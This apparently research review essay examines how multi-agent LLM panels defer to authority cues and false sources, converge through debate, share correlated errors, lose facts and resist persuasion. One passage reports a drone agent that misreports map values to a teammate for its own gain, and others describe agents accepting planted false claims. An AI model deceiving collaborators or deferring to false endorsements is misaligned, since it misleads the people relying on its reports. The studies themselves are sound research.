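Removing the user pattern did little to stop any of the three models from following a false source, which is the main reason Kumar and Chopra want developers to test deference to users and deference to sources separately. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user pattern did. The two patterns are nearly parallel, and Kumar and Chopra suggest that both consist mostly of a shared signal that somebody has endorsed an answer, plus a smaller part that depends on who endorsed it. They say their experiments fit this account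 but do not isolate the shared part.

In a second test, Kumar and Chopra changed the models' internal signal for who was speaking without changing the text. Moving the signal from source towards user closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two cues in the same three models, and moving it the other way made the models follow the user more. In OLMo-2, they couldn't tell the source pattern apart from the pattern for the model's ordinary assistant role. In Gemma-4, removing the pattern had almost no effect. They couldn't run these tests on the commercial models because they had no access to those models' internal states.

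Removing a related pattern, fitted to both true and false source notes, is a possible remedy. It cut the rate at which Qwen3.5 followed the false note from 42.7% to 5.2%. The rate fell less in GPT-OSS, from 59.9% to 44.0%, and in OLMo-3.1, from 83.4% to 64.0%. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the altered models still accepted true information from a source, and a panel would gain little from agents that ignored their references.

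In a working system, a false claim would more likely arrive in a retrieved document than in a note beside the question. When Kumar and Chopra moved the endorsement into such a document, Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 41.0% of the time, down from 84.9%, and GPT-OSS did so 70.3% of the time, down from 98.4%. The experiments all involve one model answering one question, so they don't show what an agent would do next with the wrong answer, or whether another agent would catch it.

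### A senior clinician in a chain of five agents

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested an authority cue in a group where other agents were supposed to catch mistakes. Five agents handled a patient's case in sequence. One added risk scores to the record, and another applied the clinical guidelines and recommended the correct treatment, Plan A. A third played a strongly biased senior clinician who preferred common diagnoses, dismissed "paper data" and recommended the wrong treatment, Plan B. An auditor then checked for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors, and a summariser issued the final plan.

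In one condition, the auditor and the summariser received no hint that the clinician was an authority. In the other, their instructions stressed the clinician's experience but also noted that authorities may be wrong. The final plan was wrong in all ten runs that stressed the clinician's experience and in none of the ten that didn't.

In both conditions, the clinician gave the bad advice after the guideline agent had given correct advice, so neither the content nor the position of the bad advice can explain the change. The warning that authorities may be wrong didn't protect the patient either. This result is stronger evidence of harmful deference than the text-rating conversations, because the case had a right answer and an earlier agent had already given it.

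The auditor was a weak safeguard by design, although Huang and colleagues describe its failure as the collapse of a safeguard. Its instructions limited it to procedural checks and told it not to introduce its own clinical reasoning, so if Plan B contained no dosing error or fatal allergy, the auditor had little to object to. The summariser had more freedom and still sided with the clinician. The ten identical outcomes show that the cue reliably changed the result in this case, but not how often a similar cue would do so in others. An agent told that a colleague is highly experienced may also reasonably read this as advice on whom to trust.

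In another test in the same study, seven fast-searching agents found a false news story on well-known outlets with high engagement, while three slower agents found the correction on specialist sites. A summarising agent then judged whether the story was true, and got it wrong in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues treat this as majority influence, but the seven agents also based their confidence on the standing and popularity of their sources, so the test can't separate the majority's influence from that of the outlets.

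Holding an office didn't make an agent firm, either. In a debate over a faulty phone, a moderator with the final decision initially favoured the correct software fix. Seven analysts argued for slowing the processor and three engineers for the fix. By the last round, the moderator had dropped its initial choice in all four runs. Choi and colleagues' idea that titled agents keep their positions may therefore apply to a conversation between two agents but fail once several argue against the titled one. A judge's title may not be enough to keep its ruling independent in an agent court.

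### Authorities with something to gain

Unlike the titled referees, the verified source and the senior clinician, a party to a dispute has something to gain from being believed. Suppose two agents disagree about whether one delivered the work it had promised, and the one complaining is labelled "platform administrator". If it would complain whether or not the work had arrived, its complaint is no evidence either way, however senior it is.

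Rank can still entitle the administrator to give instructions. Kumar and Chopra distinguish which instructions an agent should follow from which factual statements it should believe, and point out that training on the first doesn't settle the second. An agent might correctly refuse a document's order to abandon its task and still believe the document's false account of that task. In a dispute, an agent that rightly obeys an administrator's instructions also risks accepting the administrator's version of events.

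Even a small private interest can distort what a well-placed agent reports. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, one drone agent could see the value of every square on a map and had to pass the values to a second drone that couldn't. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. The first drone misreported values in all eight runs, 72 of 128 in total. It mostly swapped neighbouring values, marking a good square as mediocre and a mediocre one as good. In one published run, the second drone chose an overrated square in all four rounds, which left better ones for the first. The second drone had no other information that would let it discount a report from a colleague who stood to benefit, so its trust was not deference to a title.

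## How disagreement disappears over rounds

Disagreement on a panel is useful even when the majority is right. A split vote marks a case as doubtful, which helps a developer who can check only some cases. Shu had seven agents judge 600 pieces of code. Their blind majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 cases that split four to three, and on 85.5% of the rest. A close vote also leaves room for outside evidence, since a test result that replaces one judge can change a four-to-three decision but not a unanimous one.

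A case is pivotal if changing one vote would change the majority. When an odd-sized panel votes on a yes-or-no question, only cases decided by one vote are pivotal. Replacing a ballot cuts the lead by at most two, so a lead of three or more survives.

The same reasoning limits what an outside ballot can add:

change in accuracy = share of cases that are pivotal × (share of those the ballot corrects − share of those it spoils).

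About 16% of the blind votes in Shu's experiment were pivotal. Replacing one judge with a test result raised accuracy on those cases by an average of 5.83 points across the seven judges it could replace, which is about one point over all 600 cases. The gain is uncertain, because the error range on the 5.83 points runs from −1.1 to 12.6.

### Seven judges and a test result

The seven judges came from seven providers and ranged from GPT-4o mini (2024) to DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026). They judged code that seven other models had written for programming problems with large sets of tests. A solution counted as right if it passed every test, but the judges never saw the test results.

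Each judge first voted blind on whether a solution was correct. In each of three debate rounds, it then saw the other six judges' anonymous verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and voted again. The outside ballot came from running a fixed fifth of the tests, so it could miss bugs. Shu substituted this ballot for each judge's vote in turn, which made 2,037 substitutions per round across the 291 solutions with usable votes in every round.

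| Round | Unanimous votes | Pivotal cases | Verdicts that changed | Majority right | Substitutions that changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% | 8 |
| Debate 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.78% | 92.4% | 0 |
| Debate 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.74% | 92.4% | 0 |
| Debate 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.10% | 92.4% | 0 |

The first round of debate produced 93% of the total rise in unanimity, but the majority became right on only two more solutions. All eight successful substitutions corrected a wrong majority, but they came from only two solutions, where the ballot could replace any of the four judges on the winning side. Debate could therefore reduce the test ballot's effect only slightly on these 291 solutions. Two pivotal cases remained after the first round, but the ballot changed neither, so it must have agreed with the majority in both.

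Debate also removed the dissent from the panel's wrong verdicts. When the judges voted blind, the majority was wrong on 24 solutions, and 16 of those votes were split. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, all unanimously. One judge had caught a bug but changed its verdict after reading its peers' responses, writing that the "majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

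Shu concludes that debate erased a signal, split votes, that had flagged two-thirds of the errors. On these 291 solutions, though, the signal was weak. About 176 of the blind votes were split, so the majority was wrong in about 9% of split votes and about 7% of unanimous ones. Finding two-thirds of the errors by rechecking every split vote would have meant rechecking three-fifths of the solutions. Over the full 600 solutions, a four-to-three vote was a much better warning of error.

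### How much of the agreement came from peers

Shu reran the first debate round under three other conditions to see what had made the judges agree. In one, the judges were only asked to take a second careful look. In another, they saw random verdicts with stock reasons, which carried no information about the code. In the third, they saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasons. The table covers the 280 solutions with usable votes in every condition. The last two figures are calculated from the published shares.

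| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| Blind vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| A request to look again, with no peers | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Peers' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

The second look alone produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity, and adding the peers' bare verdicts brought this to 91.5%. Most of the judges' changes therefore count as reconsideration instability. The term suggests random wavering, but judges given only a second look moved towards one another without any contact. Shu doesn't explain why. The judges may have corrected careless mistakes from the first pass, or being asked to take care may push models with similar training towards the same verdict.

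Peers seem to have affected which way judges changed their verdicts more than how often they changed them. Judges changed 10.4% to 11.8% of their verdicts in all four conditions. In the real debate, 96.3% of the changes went towards the majority shown. When the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority. The 89.5% probably overstates the influence of the random verdicts, because 82% of them were "correct" and some judges may already have been moving towards "correct".

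The judges also differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts after seeing those of their peers. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts, and GPT-4o mini changed 24.1%. The ranking of the seven judges was almost the same when the peers' verdicts were random, so a developer could use random verdicts to find which models change theirs most easily.

All of these results come from solutions that were easier than average. Shu permanently dropped a solution as soon as any judge gave a reply that the scoring program couldn't read, which left 323 of the 600 after one debate round and 291 after three. Of the solutions dropped in the first debate round, 31.1% had been pivotal in the blind vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The blind majority had been right on 70.8% of the dropped solutions and 92.0% of the remaining ones. Shu compared the same 291 solutions throughout because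 comparing the blind votes on all 600 with later votes on only the remaining solutions would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses in the first debate round. Shu removed it and found that unanimity among the other six rose from 55.4% to 95.3%. But that check covers only 298 solutions, so it provides little evidence about the contested cases that dropped out. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, one round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and unanimous errors from one to seven.

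### Votes that agree before anyone talks

Judges that converge without contact probably had much in common from the start. To measure this overlap, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families vote blind on the same 1,000 questions. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each question gave two sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the most common label from 100 human annotators as the right answer.

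For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions and 0 if one judge's errors have nothing to do with the other's. The average over all pairs was 0.391. The effective number of votes translates this into the number of independent voters that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

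where k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation. The formula comes from asking how much chance error remains after averaging. If each vote has variance v, the average of k correlated votes has variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k, and the average of n independent votes has variance v ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. For the nine judges,

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.13 = 2.18.

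Adding more similar judges hardly helps, because five already provide about 1.96 effective votes and the number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is about 2.6 here.

All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same ability would be unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such questions. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so disagreement was a far better warning of error here than among Shu's 291 solutions.

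The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best judge 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and estimating each one's typical mistakes. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, apparently because the best models fail on the same hard questions. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike, and the effective number dropped to 1.94.

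Some of these shared errors may not be errors, but that can't be the whole explanation. Kohli chose a third of the questions from those on which people disagreed most. If every judge picks a reasonable reading that most people didn't, the method counts nine matching mistakes. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. By Kohli's estimate, ten people provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the question set.

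### Whose answer the group settles on

The same formula shows how much independence debate removes. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran panels of three copies of the same model on 2,400 questions about knowledge, morals and safety. They used three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In a control called reflection, the same agents revised their answers alone for the same number of rounds.

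After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided them, three debating agents provided 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, while three reflecting agents provided 1.70 to 2.10. By the formula, the correlations were about 0.90 to 0.97 with debate and 0.21 to 0.38 with reflection. Between 94% and 99% of debating groups ended unanimous, compared with about 36% of reflecting groups.

Reflection left far more disagreement in Batra and colleagues' study than a second look did among Shu's judges, where roughly seven in ten split votes became unanimous without any input from peers. Shu's judges chose between two verdicts, with random variation kept to a minimum, and were asked to take a second careful look. In Batra and colleagues' study, many of the questions had more than two options, and the agents answered with random variation switched on. The amount of disagreement that survives private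 reconsideration seems to depend on such details, so neither figure is a general rate.

Groups usually agreed on the answer that was already ahead. When the blind vote split two to one and the group later became unanimous, it chose the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a majority vote without debate would have given the same result. This helps explain why three rounds of debate improved on the blind majority by only about half a point to 1.2 points, and why the gain for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after reflection.

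Batra and colleagues also tested when an agent's answer changes. They took replies in which an agent had switched answers, removed the reasoning it had written after reading its peers, and made it answer at once. With Qwen3.5-9B, the immediate answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of switches during debate and 22.3% during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. In many cases, then, the agent switched before it wrote its reasons, so the reasons in a debate transcript may have had little to do with the change.

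The peers' reasoning still mattered on Qwen, where it shifted the agent's preference more than twice as much as the bare answer did. In the code experiment, adding reasons to the peers' verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points. The two measures aren't comparable, because reasoning can strongly shift the preference of a judge that would have switched anyway after seeing only the verdicts.

The peer's description also changed its influence. Batra and colleagues introduced the peer as a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The record influenced all three models more than the title did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to the record is more sensible than deferring to unsupported titles, as agents did in earlier experiments, although the agents still could not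 check the stated record.

### Agreement without shared reasons or facts

Agents may give the same answer for incompatible reasons. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) describe three agents that all recommend atropine for a patient with a dangerously slow heartbeat. Each gives a different mechanism for how the drug works, and at most one can be right. A vote would count this as full agreement, but a doctor who relied on the explanations could make a mistake with the next patient.

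Wang and Yang measured how debate changes agents' reasoning by splitting it into steps and comparing the steps of agents that had chosen the same answer. One program detected contradictions and another scored similarity in meaning. They tested three copies of Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, on two sets of about 500 medical questions. After one round of debate, the share of matched steps that contradicted each other fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on the first set and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the second. Similarity also fell, from 0.801 to 0.787 on the first set and from 0.801 to 0.769 on the second. Wang and Yang conclude that debate removes visible contradictions without bringing the agents' reasons closer together.

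The drop in similarity is small, and Wang and Yang's combined measure of alignment showed no clear difference between debate and independent voting on the first set, where every question had four options. The fall in contradictions is uncertain, because they had to leave out questions on which no two agents agreed. These questions made up 15.2% of the first set and 14.2% of the second after debate, up from 0.4% and 5.6% before it, and were probably the harder ones. When Wang and Yang assumed the worst about the excluded questions, contradictions were more common after debate than in independent votes.

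Debate left a surprising number of panels with no majority, given how reliably it produced agreement elsewhere. Wang and Yang interpret this as disagreement that debate created. Some replies may instead have had no readable answer, since 5.0% of the agreeing agents in a sample of 100 questions wrote no identifiable reasoning steps after debate.

Similar reasons aren't always better. Wang and Yang count it as a severe failure when agents reach the right answer by different, compatible routes, but if a panel is supposed to supply independent votes, two sound arguments are better evidence than one argument repeated. They also tried requiring each agent to name a medical fact behind every claim and to take a stance on its peers' claims. This raised similarity to about 0.91 on both sets, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points with Qwen and 6.0 with Llama 3.3. Neither drop was statistically significant.

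Facts that agents bring to a debate can also drop out of it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 710 moral disputes from an online forum and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split the background of each case into short factual statements and marked those whose omission could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned position, and the group talked for three rounds. All agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5.

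Before the discussion, the agents' statements together contained nearly all the critical facts. By the third round, between 21.7% and about 72% of those facts had disappeared from everyone's replies, depending on the model, the type of case and which agents could read each other. GPT-4.1 lost the most. When every agent could read every other, groups of GPT-4.1 agents kept 65.9% of the critical facts on news stories after one round, 43.5% after two and 32.2% after three. Groups whose agents had no contact lost only 19.2% over three rounds, so summarising and answering one another caused most of the loss. The facts that survived tended to be more general than those that were lost.

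Disagreement among GPT-4.1 agents also fell from round to round. Wan and colleagues measured it with a score that is highest when the agents split evenly between yes and no and zero when they all agree. In 58.7% to 75.6% of cases, the final majority matched the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly. Guessing would match about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so the pull towards the model's own answer is moderate.

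These figures count facts that agents stopped repeating, but an agent may still consider facts it no longer mentions. Part of the loss is ordinary summarising. Wan and colleagues tested whether the loss mattered by having GPT-5 reconstruct each case from the facts that remained in at least one agent's last reply. GPT-5 judged the reconstruction misleading in 64.5% of the moral disputes and 58.4% of the news stories. In another test, groups misjudged 19.2% of the cases that a single agent had judged correctly with all the facts. That test could only reveal harm, because it left out every case that a group might have corrected.

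Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve the facts. On news stories, a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 64.8% for groups of only Gemini 3 agents and 71.5% for groups of only Qwen 3.5 agents. The mixed group did about as well as the average of its members, so its advantage over GPT-4.1 probably came from including models that drop fewer facts.

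### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

On questions with no right answer, debate can also turn a weak shared preference into a unanimous one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted a model that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Here, each agent chooses between two options. The group's lean is +1 if everyone picks the first option, −1 if everyone picks the second and 0 if the group is evenly split. On average, it changes from one round to the next according to

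next lean = tanh[(c × n × current lean + b) ÷ T].

In this formula, c is the strength of conformity, n is the number of peers each agent sees, and b is the agents' own bias towards one option. T is the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

The outcome depends mainly on whether c × n ÷ T is above or below 1. With a slight bias of b ÷ T = 0.05, 52.5% of the agents choose the favoured option in the blind round. If c × n ÷ T is 0.5, that share settles at about 55%. If it is 2, the share climbs to 57%, 67%, 81%, 93% and 97% over the next five rounds. Larger groups and lower temperatures both make this near-unanimity more likely. The threshold is sharp only in very large groups. In groups of three to ten agents, chance makes the change gradual.

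Okawa tested the model on tasks where any consensus counts as bias, such as choosing between the symbols O and I, or deciding whether a man or a woman should get a management role. At low temperatures, groups of Llama 3.1 405B agents (2024) moved from moderate bias to near-complete consensus within a few rounds, as the formula predicted. In a more realistic task, GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios together. At a temperature of 0.1, they settled on portfolios concentrated heavily in American companies within one or two rounds. The effect was weaker at temperatures of 0.8 and above.

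Low temperature would produce agreement even without conformity. If c is zero, the formula reduces to tanh(b ÷ T), which also approaches 1 as T falls. Copies of one model share the same bias, so they make the same choice when little is left to chance. Unanimity at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence that the agents influenced one another, and growth in the lean after the blind round is better evidence. Okawa's estimates of c from the debates were below zero for the GPT models, so these models tended to move away from their peers. Groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still reached biased consensus at low temperatures, so their own bias may explain more of that consensus than conformity does.

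The model predicts that mixing agents that run on different language models weakens lock-in, because they differ in bias and in how strongly they respond to peers. In groups of three at a temperature of 1.2, the final lean ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 when all the agents ran on the same language model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 when the group combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. The protection depends on the models leaning in different directions, because a mixed group can still lock into a bias that its models share. The judges from seven model families in Kohli's experiment, for example, shared many of their errors.

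## When agents refuse to change their minds

Some groups of agents argue for dozens of turns and finish with almost the same positions they started with, while agents in other experiments conform after one round. These results mostly come from different setups, and a few researchers have changed one feature of the setup at a time.

### A jury that almost always hangs

In the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, eleven of twelve jurors first vote to convict a young man of killing his father, and the one dissenter, Juror 8, gradually wins the others over. Ersoz (2026) had agents replay the deliberation in *12 Angry AI Agents*. Each agent received the same eight items of evidence and a persona from the film, with an occupation, biases, a way of speaking, arguments to raise and a starting vote. Another model chose who spoke next and made sure Juror 8 got turns. All twelve agents voted after every twelve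 turns. A run ended when the vote was unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change, which counted as a hung jury.

Ersoz ran three versions of the experiment with GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, an open model from 2025. The first followed the film. The second removed the starting votes from the personas, and the third added an instruction to weigh all the evidence fairly and accept sound counter-arguments. Each model ran each version three times, for 18 runs in total.

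| Version | GPT-4o: vote changes per run | GPT-4o: turns per run | Llama-4-Scout: vote changes per run | Llama-4-Scout: turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the film | 1.0 | 44.0 | 2.0 | 60.0 |
| No starting votes | 0.7 | 64.0 | 3.3 | 61.3 |
| Told to be open-minded | 1.0 | 44.0 | 6.0 | 72.0 |

Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. The exception was a Llama-4-Scout jury without starting votes, which acquitted after six vote changes. Six changes can make twelve jurors unanimous only if at least six already favoured acquittal, so in this run a lone dissenter did not win over eleven others.

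The hung juries fit the research on conformity better than they seem to. Eleven of the twelve agents began in the majority, and an agent that tends to follow the majority has no reason to leave it. Only Juror 8 faced the kind of pressure that Asch put on his subjects, and if he alone had changed his vote, the verdict would have been guilty. But his persona describes him as "unshakeable in his commitment to justice". In their personas, Juror 3 is "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", Juror 2 tends to go along with the majority, and Juror 12 tends to go along with whichever side seems to be winning. Agents that played these parts faithfully would mostly have kept their original votes.

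Removing the starting votes probably didn't remove the jurors' opinions. Ersoz reports removing only the explicit vote, but the published description of Juror 8 says elsewhere that he is the only one who first votes not guilty, and Juror 3's certainty is part of his personality.

The stopping rule also limits what the runs can show. Ersoz argues that it separates real deadlock from running out of time, since juries could have continued for 150 turns and none went past 84. But a jury in which nobody changed a vote stopped after 36 turns, when each juror had spoken three times on average. GPT-4o's juries in the film version averaged fewer than four turns per juror. Some jurors might have changed their votes if the runs had continued.

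### Whether alignment training explains the difference

Over nine runs with each model, GPT-4o jurors changed a vote about eight times and Llama-4-Scout jurors 34 times. Ersoz attributes the difference to how intensively the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's replies shape its later behaviour. In Ersoz's view, GPT-4o's heavier training taught it to be consistent, so it treats giving up a position as bad behaviour.

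The experiment can't establish this because the two models also differ in size, design and training data, and Ersoz acknowledges that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's exact training procedure. A proper test would compare versions of one model that had received different amounts of this training. It is also unclear whether the training should make agents more or less willing to change their minds, because Du and colleagues suspected it of making them agreeable.

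Llama-4-Scout's agents may have changed some of their votes because they were acting out the film's script. They sometimes announced a unanimous verdict that the votes didn't support, wrote stage directions for leaving the room, or ended with "THE END." Their personas also contain parts of the plot, such as Juror 9 being the first to side with Juror 8. In the film version, the few jurors who changed their votes did so almost exactly in the film's order, although with so few changes this could be luck.

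GPT-4o, too, changes its answer readily in some settings. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) gave two agents opposing prewritten answers and let them respond to each other once. When neither GPT-4o agent had a persona, an agent adopted its partner's answer in about 83% of cases on graduate-level science questions and 68% on contested claims about politics and ethics. GPT-4o had the same training in the film jury, where it rarely gave way, so training alone can't explain the difference.

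### Simulated jurors who read the defendant's statement

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested jurors who decided alone. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged 500 invented American criminal cases, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer checked. Each model played twelve jurors whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each juror judged a case twice, with and without the defendant's statement, and either acquitted the defendant or chose a charge to convict on. The statements were about 15 sentences long and offered justifications, remorse or appeals to sympathy.

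Wu had an expert grade each charge for severity and counted a decision as unchanged if its severity was the same with and without the statement. Each of the 20 models left between 68% and 86% of its decisions unchanged, and 11 left between 70% and 80%. When the statement changed a decision, 14 models became harsher more often than milder. Some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt.

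Wu sees this as similar to how people behave, citing a rule from legal studies that around 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks. That figure is second-hand, from a 1966 book on juries and a litigation consultancy's 2022 article. In a small comparison Wu ran, twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. They kept the same severity 70% of the time, and the models did so 62% to 89% of the time on those cases, depending on the model.

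The matching percentages make the comparison look stronger than it is. The people gave a verdict, read the statement and then decided whether to change their verdict. The models gave their two verdicts in separate calls, so a model reading the statement had no earlier verdict to defend. Its unchanged decisions show that the statement seldom outweighed the rest of the file, but not that the model refused to change its mind. The jurors also did not hear from one another, so the study provides no evidence about resistance to peers.

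Reactions can also differ when rates of change are similar. On the 25 shared cases, the statement made the human verdicts 0.29 points harsher on average, on a scale from 0 to 15. It made GPT-5 Mini's verdicts 0.50 points milder and Qwen3's 0.92 points harsher.

### Why agents yield in one setting and hold firm in another

Whether an agent yields or refuses to change its mind could depend on its persona, its own earlier answer, the kind of question or the model.

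Assigning an agent an identity seems to have little effect on how often it keeps its answer. Li and colleagues kept the starting answers fixed and changed only the agent's identity, such as woman, man, Black or Asian. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, agents with a persona kept their answers at a rate that differed from the rate without one by an average of 4.3 percentage points. However, these personas lacked the opinions and temperaments that Ersoz's jurors had.

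Instructions about temperament can have a larger effect. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), Bilgin, Sami and colleagues gave each agent instructions that stated a belief, its strength from 1 to 5, and the agent's level of open-mindedness. Raising only the open-mindedness made all three models change their beliefs more often after reading a counter-argument. In the film jury, the instruction to be open-minded tripled Llama-4-Scout's vote changes but left GPT-4o's the same.

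Bilgin and colleagues then gave one agent a belief of maximum strength and instructed it to be as open-minded as possible. The belief was either the correct answer to an exam question or the better-supported view of an ethics case. Other agents argued against it for four rounds. The table shows how often the agent changed its belief.

| Model | Exam question, one opponent | Exam question, three opponents | Ethics case, one opponent | Ethics case, four opponents |
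|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 47.0% |

These rates are low for agents with such open-minded instructions, which suggests that a strongly worded belief can keep an agent from changing its mind. But every agent under pressure had such a belief, so Bilgin and colleagues can't show how much it contributed. An experiment on the film jury could settle the question by comparing the same twelve agents with and without personas, starting from the same eleven-to-one split.

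Researchers have more directly tested the second explanation, that agents keep an earlier answer because they can still see it. In *Silent Dissent*, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when its earlier answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it was visible. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), hiding the earlier answer raised the rate at which models changed their minds from 17.2% to 33.2%. Models in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) also committed to a view more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement, though the effect was weaker in newer models. A persona that includes an opinion may have a similar effect, because the opinion stays in the agent's instructions at every turn.

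The effect could also explain why newer models hold firm without personas. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had two or three agents debate 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. The agents ran on versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. They ended with the same option they had first chosen in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

Many of the unchanged answers came from agents that had little to disagree about. When agents had no instruction about tone, 65% to 92% of their replies strongly agreed with the message they were answering. Qian therefore secretly told one agent in a pair to oppose its partner's central conclusion. The partner changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. The partner usually objected to the opposition, whereas half of the replies at the same point in the ordinary debates expressed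 strong agreement.

The agents' probabilities suggest that stating an answer strengthened their commitment to it more than debate weakened it. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it later chose an average probability of 45.9% when it had seen only the question, and 93.0% once its own answer was part of the conversation. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Arguments still had some effect on Qwen3.8-27B. After a peer pushed back, its most likely rating of its earlier reasoning dropped from complete agreement to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases, even though its chosen option barely moved.

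These results look very different from those of Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, who shifted the word choices of other 2026 models by an average of 49 points. Their models saw no earlier answer of their own and read the choices of ten unanimous participants, while Qian's agents could see their first answers and faced one or two peers. Seeing an earlier answer may explain much of the difference, but the studies also differed in the number of peers and the type of question.

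Nobody has cleanly tested whether agents yield more on factual questions than on matters of judgement. The belief experiment used the same procedure for both, and Phi-4 yielded more often on ethics cases while the other two models yielded less often. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o yielded more on science questions than on contested claims, while DeepSeek-V3 yielded 57% of the time on science and 75% on the claims. Their two tasks also used different rules. On the contested claims, the agent had to state its position without giving reasons, a rule the researchers added because it made some models easier to persuade.

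How often an agent changes its mind depends on the model. With four opponents and the same ethics cases, GPT-4o mini changed its belief 0.8% of the time and Phi-4 47.0%. This comparison doesn't show which part of the models' training or design causes the difference. Of the four explanations, the earlier answer and the model have the best support, because changing either one alone has produced large effects.

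### Why a rigid panel is no safer

Rigid agents preserve dissent. In every run of the film jury, Juror 8 kept raising reasonable doubts, whether or not the others responded. But a blind vote also preserves dissent, and it takes far less computation than a debate. If no agent ever changes its vote, the panel's final vote is the same as its first.

Whether agents use evidence depends on when they change their answers, not on how often. One way to measure this is

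selectivity = share of answers that change when the new evidence is good − share that change when it is bad.

An agent that never changes its answer scores 0 (0 − 0), as does one that always gives way (1 − 1). A useful checker needs a score well above zero, and few of the agents in these experiments come close. Hao and colleagues' figures give a score of about 9 points (33.1% − 24.4%) for GPT-4o agents that had kept their answers when simply asked again. The small models tested by Qu and colleagues score about −5 points (51.5% − 56.8%) on questions they had initially got wrong.

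Agents that seem to hold firm when they are right may just be stubborn. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents in the minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one. An agent that kept its answer 70% of the time regardless of the evidence would show the same pattern, since it would keep 70% of its right answers and correct at most 30% of its wrong ones.

The jury experiments suggest that agents can mention evidence without using it. Every film jury cited at least six of the eight items of evidence, but Ersoz found that juries that cited more items did not change more votes. Jurors could be swayed, but often by something irrelevant to guilt. Among Wu's jurors, a match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background predicted a milder verdict in more models than emotion or remorse in the statement did.

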